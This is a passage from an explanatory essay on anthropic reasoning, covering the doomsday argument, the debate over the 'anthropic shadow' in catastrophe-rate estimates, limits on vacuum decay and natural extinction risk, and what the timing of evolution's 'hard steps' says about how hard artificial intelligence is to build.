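The argument does not require a literal coin. Suppose you judge early and late doom "equally likely" from general considerations. The doomsday update follows if you made that judgement as though you had no idea who you are or when you live, but not if it already takes your place in history into account. Real estimates of extinction risk seem to take it into account, because people make them by thinking about the weapons, diseases and technologies of the century they know they live in. Thomas adds that if the two futures differ because of an event that has not happened yet, you already know you were not born after it. Learning your exact rank should then change your estimate very little.

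Thomas's principle also has a weakness. A large enough universe may contain exact duplicates of you in surroundings you can't distinguish from your own, so you can never fully know where you are. Suppose the population of the late-doom world consists of a million distant copies of the 100 billion people in the early-doom world. The principle then makes you extremely confident of late doom, for much the same reason that the presumptuous philosopher is confident of a large universe. Thomas accepts this result. It doesn't affect an ordinary forecast, provided that the expected number of your duplicates is the same whether or not humanity survives.

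### A shorter future with no cause

Even if the Carter–Leslie argument is sound, it concerns the total number of human births and gives no information about what will end them. Olum remarks that the length of our past is irrelevant to many of the things that might destroy us, since the danger comes from acquiring the means of destruction before the safeguards. The argument raises the probability of every route to a small total by the same factor, so the routes' relative probabilities don't change.

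Suppose the 1% chance of a short future consists of 0.4% from AI and 0.6% from everything else, and that every cause leads to the same total of 2×10¹¹ births. After the update, the chance of a short future caused by AI is about 36%, and the chance of one caused by anything else is about 55%, so AI's share of the risk is still two fifths. If you had thought that AI could not cause extinction, your estimate for it would remain at zero.

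The update changes the relative probabilities of different dangers only if some would strike earlier than others. It multiplies the probability of a catastrophe that stopped history at 1.2×10¹¹ births by a factor about 1.7 times as large as for one that stopped it at 2×10¹¹. So if AI is the more immediate danger, its share of the risk rises somewhat. A catastrophe that left humanity alive and numerous but permanently without good prospects would not become more probable, because the total number of births would still be large. The update also reduces the expected size of the future that any precaution could save, which affects the precaution's value.

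Under SIA, Neal's rule or Thomas's principle, the probability of extinction from AI in this example stays at 0.4%. The difference between 0.4% and 36% comes entirely from the choice of rule for reasoning about one's own position, since the calculation uses no facts about AI beyond those in the prior.

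## What past survival says about the rate of catastrophes

The doomsday argument uses only our place in the order of births, but for natural dangers we also have a long geological record. Geologists can date old eruptions and measure craters, and the obvious way to estimate how often such events will happen is to count past ones. However, observers cannot find a catastrophe in their planet's past that would have prevented them from existing. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) calls these unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow" and claims that we systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. People now also use the term for this supposed bias.

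If they are right, asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars are more dangerous than the record suggests. The same reasoning would make it much less reassuring that we have survived the Cold War and every AI system released so far.

### What survivors should expect to find

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) illustrates the worry with the asteroid, between 10 and 20 kilometres across, that struck about 65 million years ago, at the end of the age of the dinosaurs. A much smaller asteroid would not have caused the mass extinction that made room for our ancestors, and a much larger one might have left nothing alive. Humans could exist today only if the asteroid's size fell within a narrow range, so we should not be surprised to find a crater of about the right size.

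A simple model puts a number on the effect. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some period, and let Q be the chance that humanity survives one. The period passes quietly with probability 1 − P, and it contains a catastrophe that humanity survives with probability PQ. In all other cases, nobody is left to look at the record. Among the histories that still have observers, the proportion with a catastrophe in them is therefore

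PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

For eruptions at least as large as Toba, which happened in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, Ćirković takes the chance of an eruption in a period of roughly a million years as P = 0.5 and the chance that observers survive one as Q = 0.1. Out of 200 planets like ours, 100 would have an eruption, and observers would survive on only ten of those. Observers would then exist on 110 planets, of which ten, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

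The gap widens as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. With P at 0.5, the true chance is 1.5 times the survivors' frequency when Q is 0.5, and 50.5 times when Q is 0.01. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

Ćirković was originally arguing against the "rare Earth" hypothesis, which holds that planets with complex life are very unusual. Its supporters say that Earth had just the right amount of catastrophe, enough to clear the way for new kinds of animals but not enough to sterilize the planet. Ćirković replies that observers on any planet would find a record like this, so it does not tell us what happens on most planets. We should study other planetary systems to learn that. The nearby star Tau Ceti, for example, seems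 to have about ten times as much comet and asteroid material around it as the Sun, which suggests that any Earth-like planet there suffers many more impacts than Earth.

### Survival is also evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula but denies that it reveals any bias in our estimates. Thomas argues that what you should believe depends on the evidence you have, and that it doesn't matter in itself that you could not easily have had different evidence. The paper applies this to a many-period version of the same model. Before each generation there is a chance P of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, knows Q and can see from the rocks how many eruptions there have been. Thomas says that Jack should estimate P in the ordinary way, by the proportion of generations that had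 an eruption.

To see why, suppose that Q = 0.1, that there has been one eruption in 11 periods, and that Jack thinks P is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. If P is 0.5, survivors should expect to find an eruption in one period out of 11, which matches the record exactly. But life was very unlikely to survive that long if P is 0.5. It gets through each period with probability 1 − P + PQ, which is 0.91 if P is 0.1 and 0.55 if P is 0.5, so its probability of surviving all 11 periods is about 0.35 in the first case and 0.0014 in the second.

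| Evidence | Probability if P = 0.1 | Probability if P = 0.5 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 35% | 0.14% | 254:1 for P = 0.1 |
| One eruption, given survival | 11% | 39% | 3.6:1 for P = 0.5 |
| Both together | 3.8% | 0.054% | 71:1 for P = 0.1 |

The anthropic shadow, shown as 3.6:1 in the middle row, is real and favours the more dangerous hypothesis, but survival favours the safer one much more strongly. The combined odds are 71:1 in favour of the safer hypothesis. Jack would get exactly the same odds if he were comparing a 10% chance of heads with a 50% chance and the coin landed heads once in 11 tosses.

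This is not a coincidence of the numbers. The probability of a particular history with k eruptions in n periods, all of which life survives, is

Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

The first two factors are the ones that apply to a coin. The third is the chance that life survives k eruptions. It doesn't depend on P, so it cancels when Jack compares values of P. A longer record strengthens the effects of survival and the shadow together, so it doesn't change this result.

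The figure of 5.5 therefore applies to a different case, in which Jack already knows that P is 0.5 and has not yet looked at the rocks. He should then expect to find eruptions in about 1 period in 11. In fact, he knows the record and wants to estimate P. Thomas compares the mistake to ignoring the base rate of a disease. If you were very likely to be ill before a test, you may still be more likely ill than healthy after a negative result, even if that result is strong evidence that you are healthy. Similarly, among survivors, one eruption in 11 periods can be evidence for a high rate, but a high rate can remain improbable because survival had already made it so unlikely.

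Thomas finds it hard to tell exactly what Ćirković and colleagues were claiming, but their point about certain extinction is partly true. If every eruption is fatal, Jack can only find a record with no eruptions, and the true chance is presumably higher than the observed frequency of zero. The same holds for a coin that lands tails a thousand times in a row. Its chance of heads is probably a little above zero, but you should still be confident that it is very small.

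### From a coin to an Earthling

The fish-net example makes the shadow look more convincing than it is. Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past, just as a net with six-inch holes could not have caught a small fish. Thomas points out that we naturally assume the size of the holes has nothing to do with the fish. But if someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes would be good evidence that there are no small fish, even though the net still couldn't have caught one. Jack's long survival is likewise evidence that eruptions are rare, because long survival is more likely where they are.

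Survivorship bias can mislead us in the same way. As in the puzzle about Alice's two children, what we can conclude from the evidence depends on how it was obtained. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but he can learn little or nothing about the diet from this, since he would presumably have found some such centenarians even if it were unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten young people who ate this diet at random, and all of them had lived to 100, he would have strong evidence in the diet's favour.

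These comparisons do not establish which kind of case Jack is in, so Thomas starts from a case that nobody disputes and changes one thing at a time until he reaches Jack's.

1. **An ordinary coin.** Jacob tosses a coin of unknown bias many times and counts the heads. He should become confident that the chance of heads is close to the proportion he has seen.
2. **A barking dog.** Jacob's dog watches. Each time the coin lands heads, there is a known chance that she barks, but she happens to stay quiet throughout. Her silence would suggest that there were few heads if Jacob had not counted them. Since he has, the silence adds nothing, and his estimate stays the same.
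3. **A Martian.** Jill lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction, and studies the history of Earth. Eruptions correspond to heads and fatal eruptions to barks. The new feature is that eruptions affect how many people will ever exist. Thomas argues that this should not change Jill's estimate.
4. **An Earthling.** Jack is Jill's contemporary on Earth. Unlike Jill, he would not exist if there had been a fatal eruption.

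In the last step, Jack and Jill can share almost everything they know. They both know the history of Earth's eruptions, that Jack and Jill exist, and which planet each lives on. Each can also know "I am either Jack or Jill". The only important thing they cannot share is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. Whatever the value of P, someone with only the shared evidence could be either Jack or Jill, and it is natural to consider the two equally likely. Finding out which one he is therefore gives Jack no reason to revise his estimate of P.

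Thomas argues that Jack has to find out that no past eruption was fatal, just as Jill does. One might object that Jack can be sure of this without looking, but Thomas replies that Jack relies on knowing that he lives on Earth and that many generations came before him. For all Jack could have known in advance, he might have been a Martian. This seems right. If Jack and Jill could talk, it would be strange for them to bet at different odds on the next eruption when they agree about every past one.

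Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) had already made the argument about the dog using an imaginary planet, where a catastrophe sometimes turns the sky permanently from blue to green without harming anyone. People who still have a blue sky will on average find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate implies. Yet they can ignore the colour of the sky when estimating the rate, because a blue sky is also more likely if catastrophes are rare.

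### Who can reject the reply

The step from the dog to the Martian is the most controversial. It requires Jill to match her confidence to the known chances. If she learned that P was 0.5, for example, she would have to give each eruption a probability of 0.5 before looking at the record. Thomas used this principle against the doomsday argument. He adds that our ordinary reasoning about coins should not depend on how many people a coin toss might later bring into existence.

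A supporter of SSA can object that Jill should apply the known chances before she knows who she is. Learning that she is Jill would then favour histories with fewer people, as in the doomsday argument, so she should assign fatal eruptions a probability higher than their known chance. SIA cancels this shift, so Thomas's reply is consistent with SIA, though it doesn't rely on it.

Another option is to refuse to count survival as evidence at all, as Jonas Moss at first did in the comments on Crisford's post. Moss argued that because we can only observe worlds with survivors, we should take survival for granted when we calculate how likely our evidence is. This removes the top row of the table above and leaves the 3.6:1 ratio in favour of the more dangerous hypothesis. Moss imagined someone outside our universe who keeps sampling worlds until he gets one with a blue sky. He would learn nothing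 from the colour of the sky in his sample, because he was certain to end up with a blue one. Earth's survival was not guaranteed in this way.

Crisford replied with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If survival is not evidence, you still have no idea which gun you are holding, so you should not mind switching guns for a second round. But a player who switches has to pull the trigger on both guns, so the chance of surviving both rounds is about 1 in 1,000, compared with about 1 in 2 for a player who keeps the same gun. Moss agreed that it looked incoherent to take survival for granted when learning about the guns but not when deciding what to do, and withdrew the defence.

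Similarly, suppose we knew that catastrophes were much more frequent on one of two habitable planets, but not which one. If ours had a quiet history, it would be foolish to move to the other on the grounds that our survival was no evidence that our planet was the safer one.

### Whether SSA brings the shadow back

Rejecting Thomas's premise does not automatically restore the shadow, because SSA also counts survival as evidence. Taylor (2023), in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, works through a Cold War example. Suppose a cold war is equally likely to be high-risk, causing human extinction 99% of the time, or low-risk, causing it 10% of the time. A billion people live before the war, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. You live after the war.

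Humanity had a 1% chance of surviving if the risk was high and a 90% chance if it was low. On either hypothesis, a world that survives has two billion people, half of whom live after the war. Under SSA, your position after the war therefore does not favour either hypothesis, and the odds are 90:1 for low risk, the same as under SIA. Taylor notes that the two rules can disagree only when the worlds compatible with your evidence have different populations.

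Commenters on Taylor's post replied that the populations do differ if there are many planets. Suppose there are a hundred, each with its own cold war, and the risk is either high on all of them or low on all of them. If the risk is high, one planet survives, so a hundred groups of a billion people live before a war and one group lives after. A random observer then has a 1 in 101 chance of living after. If the risk is low, 90 planets survive and the chance is 90 in 190. The likelihood ratio is now only 48:1.

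| Rule | Odds for low risk, for someone living after the war |
|---|---|
| SIA | 90:1 |
| SSA, one planet | 90:1 |
| SSA, 100 planets, everyone in the reference class | 48:1 |
| SSA, 100 planets, only people living after a war in the class | 1:1 |

Lukas Finnveden raised the same point about Thomas's paper in the discussion under Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that shares the paper's title. Trammell replied that the difference between 90:1 and 48:1 is just the doomsday argument, which Finnveden found compelling. This fits the numbers, since the low-risk universe has 190 billion people, the high-risk universe has 101 billion, and dividing 90 by the ratio of these populations gives 48. SSA favours the high-risk universe because it has fewer people, whether or not anyone is trying to correct a historical record.

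The 1:1 in the last row is the full anthropic shadow. If your reference class contains only people living after a cold war, you were certain to find yourself living after one, so your survival is no evidence about the risk. Crisford argues that SSA produces the shadow only if there are many inhabited planets and your reference class is limited to observers at the same point in history as you. "The same point" is hard to define for alien species. It could mean 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, or 100,000 years after they learned to talk, and there seems to be no good reason to prefer either definition.

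Crisford adds that the anthropic shadow, which Bostrom helped to propose, fails Bostrom's own test because it depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Trammell doubted that anyone had argued for the reference class it needs, and Finnveden briefly searched the 2010 paper and found no mention of SSA or reference classes. A commenter on Taylor's post adds that making the class depend on when you live undoes the doomsday argument, which would be a problem for anyone who wanted to use both arguments to show that we are in danger.

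Finnveden pointed out that the disagreement disappears if safe and dangerous planets exist in the same universe. Suppose half of all young Earth-like planets are safe, with P = 0.1, and half are dangerous, with P = 0.5, while Q = 0.1 as before. After 11 periods, survivors on safe planets outnumber those on dangerous planets by 254 to 1. Someone who picked a survivor at random would be right to expect a safe planet, even if the reference class contained only survivors.

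This example also supports part of Ćirković's original argument, because survivors who assumed their own planet was typical would be badly mistaken. Half of the planets started out violent. But the survivors would usually be right about the rate of eruptions on their own planet. In the same forum discussion, Scott Alexander asked how Thomas could reject the anthropic shadow when we use selection effects to explain why we live on one of the few planets that can support life. Trammell replied that Earth's history gives us growing evidence that Earth is hospitable, but that we would be confused to conclude the same about other planets.

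### Planets that formed late

Some dangers would have the same rate everywhere, so we cannot reason from a mixture of safe and dangerous planets. The main example is vacuum decay. Physicists have speculated that empty space is not in its lowest-energy state. If part of it dropped to a lower state, a bubble would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. We could not see such a bubble coming, so we can infer little from never having seen one.

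Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to find a limit on the rate of such catastrophes that does not rely on our own survival. Some people had feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might set off vacuum decay, or create a black hole or a "strangelet", a lump of hypothetical matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. An official report had reassured them that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time. Tegmark and Bostrom argued that this reassurance was incomplete, because even if vacuum decay typically sterilized a region of space every 10,000 years, we would necessarily find ourselves in a region that had so far escaped it.

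For black holes and strangelets, they could use evidence from places whose destruction would not have affected us. Nothing has converted any of the other planets in the solar system in the past 4.6 billion years, and there are many stars more than 10 billion years old. For vacuum decay, they used the date at which Earth formed. If a region of space has a constant chance of destruction, and τ is the average time before this happens, the chance that it lasts for a time t is

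e^(−t/τ)

If τ is short, catastrophes usually strike before late-forming planets can exist, so nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied an estimate of when habitable planets form by this survival factor, then calculated, for different values of τ, how often an observer would live on a planet that formed as late as Earth. They ruled out values below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and below 1.1 billion years at 99.9% confidence. They therefore put the rate of sterilizing catastrophes at no more than about one in a billion years.

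Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that the method works only for catastrophes that can also prevent a planet from forming. An asteroid, for example, cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet. If the danger begins only when a planet forms, late planets are as likely as early ones to last long enough for observers to evolve, so the formation date gives no information about the danger. The objection is correct, but it does not apply to vacuum decay, which would prevent any later planets in the region from forming. In their extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes in an earlier draft and use the formation date mainly for vacuum decay.

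Kent also disputed Tegmark and Bostrom's conclusion about colliders. They had combined their limit with an estimate that natural collisions are at least a thousand times as likely as the collider to cause a disaster. They called the resulting risk, at most one in 10¹² a year, reassuringly small. Kent noted that on the most cautious assumptions the factor was only ten. He also doubted that any such risk was small enough to be reassuring when the loss would include all future generations.

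Thomas thinks this correction is unnecessary, because the existence of observers after 13.7 billion years is itself evidence that vacuum decay is rare. Tegmark and Bostrom take it for granted that observers evolved, then ask what the late formation of Earth adds. If we use all of the evidence, Earth's formation date drops out and we are left with the simple calculation they were trying to avoid. The chance of 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay is e^(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years. It falls below 5% when τ is less than about 4.5, which is a stronger limit than the corrected method gives.

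The two results differ by less than a factor of two, so people who reject Thomas's premise can use Tegmark and Bostrom's limit instead. Under either limit, a natural catastrophe of this kind is very unlikely within any period that matters to us.

### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimated the combined risk from all natural causes, including those nobody has thought of, using only the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual rate of extinction is a constant μ, the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). With μ at 6.9 in 100,000, or about 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is one in a million. Our survival would be about a million times more likely if the rate were very low. With μ at 1 in 87,000, the chance is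 one in ten.

On this basis, they conclude that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If they count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000. These limits describe how well different rates fit the evidence, so someone who started out nearly certain that the rate was high could still reasonably believe it is above them.

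Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that the anthropic shadow might make the evidence weaker than it seems. Humans may have needed a long time to develop the language, writing and science that let us examine our own past. If so, any species able to date its fossils would find a long history behind it, however dangerous that history had been. The team therefore recalculated the limits given that humans became observers in this sense, using four models of how this happens.

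In the simplest model, becoming observers takes a single step that has the same chance of happening every year. The correction is then small. However slow the step usually is, the strictest limit rises by a factor of only about 1.2 and the looser one by a factor of less than 2, because any observers in a dangerous world would also tend to appear early. Suppose the step takes a million years on average, but species typically die out after a thousand. Nearly all species that do become observers will have done so quickly, and will have a history of about a thousand years. Our history is much longer, so it is still evidence against a high rate of extinction.

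The correction can be severe only if becoming observers early is almost impossible. In the most extreme model, becoming observers always takes the same length of time, and if that time is close to 200,000 years, the corrected calculation lets us infer almost nothing about the risk from our history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this model implausible. If species lasted 10,000 years on average, the odds against humanity surviving this long would be more than 200 million to one. They think it would be overconfident to claim that early humans were even less likely than that to develop science unusually fast. Some people in Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

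Thomas argues that this defense was unnecessary, because even the most extreme model leaves the original limits unchanged. Suppose that becoming observers takes exactly 200,000 years. If this is true, we learned it from fossils and history, and it implies that our ancestors avoided extinction for 200,000 years. That survival is just as strong evidence of a low extinction rate as it would be if science could have arisen almost immediately. The chance that humans have become observers by now, given that they survived, does not depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels in the same way as the chance of surviving k eruptions.

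Other evidence supports the limits and doesn't depend on Thomas's argument. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates that mammal species die out at a rate of at most about 1.8 per million years of a species' existence, far below 1 in 14,000 a year. *Homo erectus* lasted for more than 1.7 million years. Counting minor ones, there have been 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. The fate of other species long ago had little effect on whether we are here to study it, so these figures are less vulnerable to selection effects.

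Survivors can also learn from near misses. If catastrophes are frequent and usually fatal, survivors should still find traces of some that were not fatal. With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, the chance that survivors of a hundred periods would find no eruptions is less than 1 in 10,000, even after conditioning on their survival. Michael Vassar, whom Taylor cites, made a similar point about nuclear war. A nuclear war would probably leave some people alive to rebuild, so if such wars were very likely, we would expect to find one in our past.

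The Toba eruption might have been a near miss, and Ćirković mentions a speculative hypothesis that it reduced humanity to about a thousand people. Later evidence makes this look doubtful. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption, and that most of the great apes show no sign of a population collapse at the time. So there is little sign that our ancestors repeatedly escaped extinction by luck. But near misses cannot help us estimate the rate of catastrophes that nobody could survive, such as vacuum decay.

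These limits apply only to dangers that our ancestors also faced. Human-made risks might be far higher, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate with John F. Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was still more than four times their most cautious limit. They name artificial general intelligence among the technologies that may bring further risks, and we can't infer how dangerous it is from having survived 200,000 years without it.

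### A catastrophe that is overdue

In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) defends the anthropic shadow but thinks most people have misunderstood the danger. He imagines that a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core has an even chance of exploding and sterilizing the planet every 100 million years. Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so the chance of no explosion so far would be 1 in 2⁴⁵, or about 1 in 35 trillion. If the shadow hides such a reactor from us, our world is far more dangerous than it looks. Even so, we would probably have tens of millions of years left, ample time to settle other planets.

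Turchin worries instead that human actions might set off a catastrophe that was already close to happening naturally, as a pin bursts an overinflated balloon. This condition, which he calls anthropic fragility, arises when some pressure has built up close to an unknown threshold, we have survived so far only by luck, and something we do adds to the pressure. Asteroids don't qualify, because we do little that could make a large impact more likely. His main example is the climate. He thinks modest warming could push the Earth into a "moist greenhouse" state with an average temperature of about 65 °C, and he recommends urgent research into ways of cooling the planet.

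The weak point is the claim that we probably live in such a lucky world. Between a reactor with an even chance of exploding every 100 million years and one with an even chance every 4.5 billion years, our survival favours the safer one by a factor of 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion. Someone who initially thought the dangerous reactor a million times more likely should now think the safer one about 18 million times more likely.

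Turchin replies that all habitable planets may have some minimum level of danger. If every planet like ours has a dangerous reactor, we could not have found ourselves on a safer one, and our survival cannot favour a hypothesis that is false everywhere. This is true, but we would need to learn from physics or geology that every such planet is dangerous. The anthropic shadow is not evidence of this and only explains why our survival does not refute it. Even with evidence from physics or geology, the odds of 1 in 35 trillion would be a reason to check the physics again.

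Turchin also criticizes climate scientists who argue that because life flourished when the Earth was very warm, about 100 million years ago, such temperatures do not trigger a moist greenhouse. He says they ignore survival bias. But if the Earth had reached a temperature that always triggers a moist greenhouse, we would not be here, and selection effects cannot weaken that inference. If the temperature triggered one only sometimes, our survival would still be evidence that it seldom does, as in the game of roulette.

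A better reason for caution, which Turchin also gives, is that we are now doing things with no close precedent. Carbon dioxide is rising quickly, and feedbacks that kept the climate stable through slower changes may not do so through a fast one. A long quiet period also doesn't show that a danger is small if the pressure behind it has been growing throughout. Neither point depends on the anthropic shadow, because both would be equally sound if Jill made them about Earth from the safety of Mars.

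## What human evolution says about how hard intelligence is to build

Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved on their planet. This complicates the argument that engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence because blind evolution did. People made this argument long before AI systems could do much. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared building intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before anyone built an aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar argument in 2010.

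*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of this argument. In the first, evolution's success shows that intelligence is not extremely difficult to produce, so engineers will find some way to build it. In the second, engineers could produce it by running artificial evolution on fast enough computers. Both assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence on Earth.

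Shulman and Bostrom test this assumption by comparing two hypotheses. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", brains can improve in small steps all the way to the human level, and human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. Under "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are so rare that human-level intelligence evolves on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins have sonar, but we could have existed without them. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth, so its presence suggests that it is not very hard to evolve. But we would find intelligence on Earth however hard it was to evolve.

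### The objection under SSA and SIA

Under SSA, the objection holds if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings. All of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 1. In the Cold War example, survival could be evidence under SSA because the reference class included people who lived before the war. There is no equivalent group here, since nobody lives on a planet before intelligence evolves there. The ratio of 1 assumes that intelligence would have evolved somewhere on either hypothesis, which at odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ requires a universe vastly larger than the part we can see.

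SSA still allows inferences about abilities that aren't necessary for observers to evolve. Suppose sonar evolves either on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them. Finding it on Earth then favours the second hypothesis by 100:1.

Under SIA, the objection fails. Non-hard Intelligence implies about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, so SIA multiplies its odds by that factor. This is the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning applied to biology. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if all other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone using SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

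But SIA does not favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. We live on a planet where intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear, and we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose quickly and almost everywhere, fewer observers might have this evidence. Advanced civilizations might also run simulations containing huge numbers of people with experiences like ours. Once such civilizations controlled most of the available resources, there would be few additional simulated people if intelligence evolved more often. SIA is therefore compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not with Hard Intelligence.

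Shulman and Bostrom recognize that many people will object to answering a biological question with almost no biological evidence. They therefore ask what the details of Earth's history show under SSA.

### Abilities that evolved more than once

Observers will always find that the traits their intelligence required evolved at least once among their ancestors, but they could exist without those traits having evolved a second time or in other lineages. Convergent evolution, in which similar abilities evolve separately, is therefore evidence that those abilities are not very hard to evolve.

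The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

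This evidence has gaps. An octopus or crow brain might work in a way that evolution could not extend to human-level intelligence, just as the methods of a chess program are of little use for other tasks. All these animals also inherited some things from the same ancestor, including neurons, which evolved only once. If that ancestor acquired them through extraordinary luck, all its descendants benefited from it. Such luck would be hard to notice. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had.

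Finally, no other living species has reached human-level intelligence. The last step might be hard, or the first species to take it might occupy the niche and prevent others from following. Convergent evolution is therefore mainly evidence that getting from the first simple nervous systems to brains like a crow's was not extremely hard. That part of evolution is especially relevant to AI, since engineers did not have to invent cells or bodies.

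### Carter's hard steps

The timing of evolution provides a different kind of evidence. In 1983 Brandon Carter compared how long intelligence typically takes to evolve with how long a planet stays habitable. The first depends on biology and the second mostly on the star, so there is no obvious reason for them to be similar. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it typically took much longer, most planets would never produce it, and the few that did would tend to do so fairly late. Humans evolved late in Earth's habitable period, so Carter concluded that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable.

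Carter suggested that the delay came from a few "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than the whole habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, explains the timing of these steps with an analogy. Suppose people have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, one after another. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and you hear only about people who finish. In one typical success, the three hardest locks took 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours, so you couldn't tell from the times which was which. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would seem to take about a quarter of an hour.

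This happens because a hard step is about equally likely to occur at any moment in the window. Its difficulty affects whether it happens in time, but hardly affects when. If n hard steps all happened within a window of length T, their dates are like n points placed at random on a line and then put in order. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, counting the time before the first step and the time after the last. All the gaps have the same average length:

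average gap = T / (n + 1)

The last step therefore happens, on average, at nT / (n + 1).

Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) applies this to Earth. Life has had about 5 billion years, and the brightening Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable in about another billion, so T is about 6 billion years. If the remaining billion years are a typical gap, then 6 / (n + 1) = 1, which gives five hard steps. We would expect them about 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 billion years after the start. In 1983 Carter had assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen, about 10 billion years in all. That left a gap of 5 billion years, which allowed only one or two steps.

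These estimates are rough because individual gaps vary by about as much as their average length. Carter considers anything from four to eight steps plausible. The estimate also depends heavily on how long Earth will remain habitable. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) argues for a longer habitable future and proportionally fewer hard steps. If 1.8 billion years remain, the same calculation gives about three steps.

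A large number of hard steps is improbable in any case. The chance that all n steps are complete by time t, given that they all fit in a window of length T, is (t/T)ⁿ. If four fifths of the window has passed, this is about 21% for seven steps and 1% for twenty. But the model doesn't limit how improbable each step is, so even one hard step could make intelligence extremely rare.

The most useful result for AI is that evolution probably did not need several extremely unlikely steps to get from an ape's brain to a human's. Suppose our evolution required five of these "hard steps", the last of which produced us, and the other four could have happened at any time in the previous 5 billion years. The chance that one of those four happened in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees is then only about 0.5%.

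The timing cannot reveal every kind of luck. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first kind to appear is usually a dead end that keeps better kinds from evolving. Intelligence would then be rare, but on the planets where it did evolve, it would arrive no later than if dead ends were uncommon.

### Whether the steps were hard

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. This spacing looks like good support for the model, although it is more regular than randomly placed steps would usually be.

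The main reason for thinking these steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations. One is that some steps may have happened several times, with only one line of descendants surviving. Biologists long believed that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into the part that carries out photosynthesis, until they realized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about it.

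The first origin of life may also have prevented a second. Early life may have eaten or outcompeted anything that began later, and the oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the chemical conditions in which life first arose. Oxygen may explain why humans appeared late, since animals need it and it took billions of years to build up.

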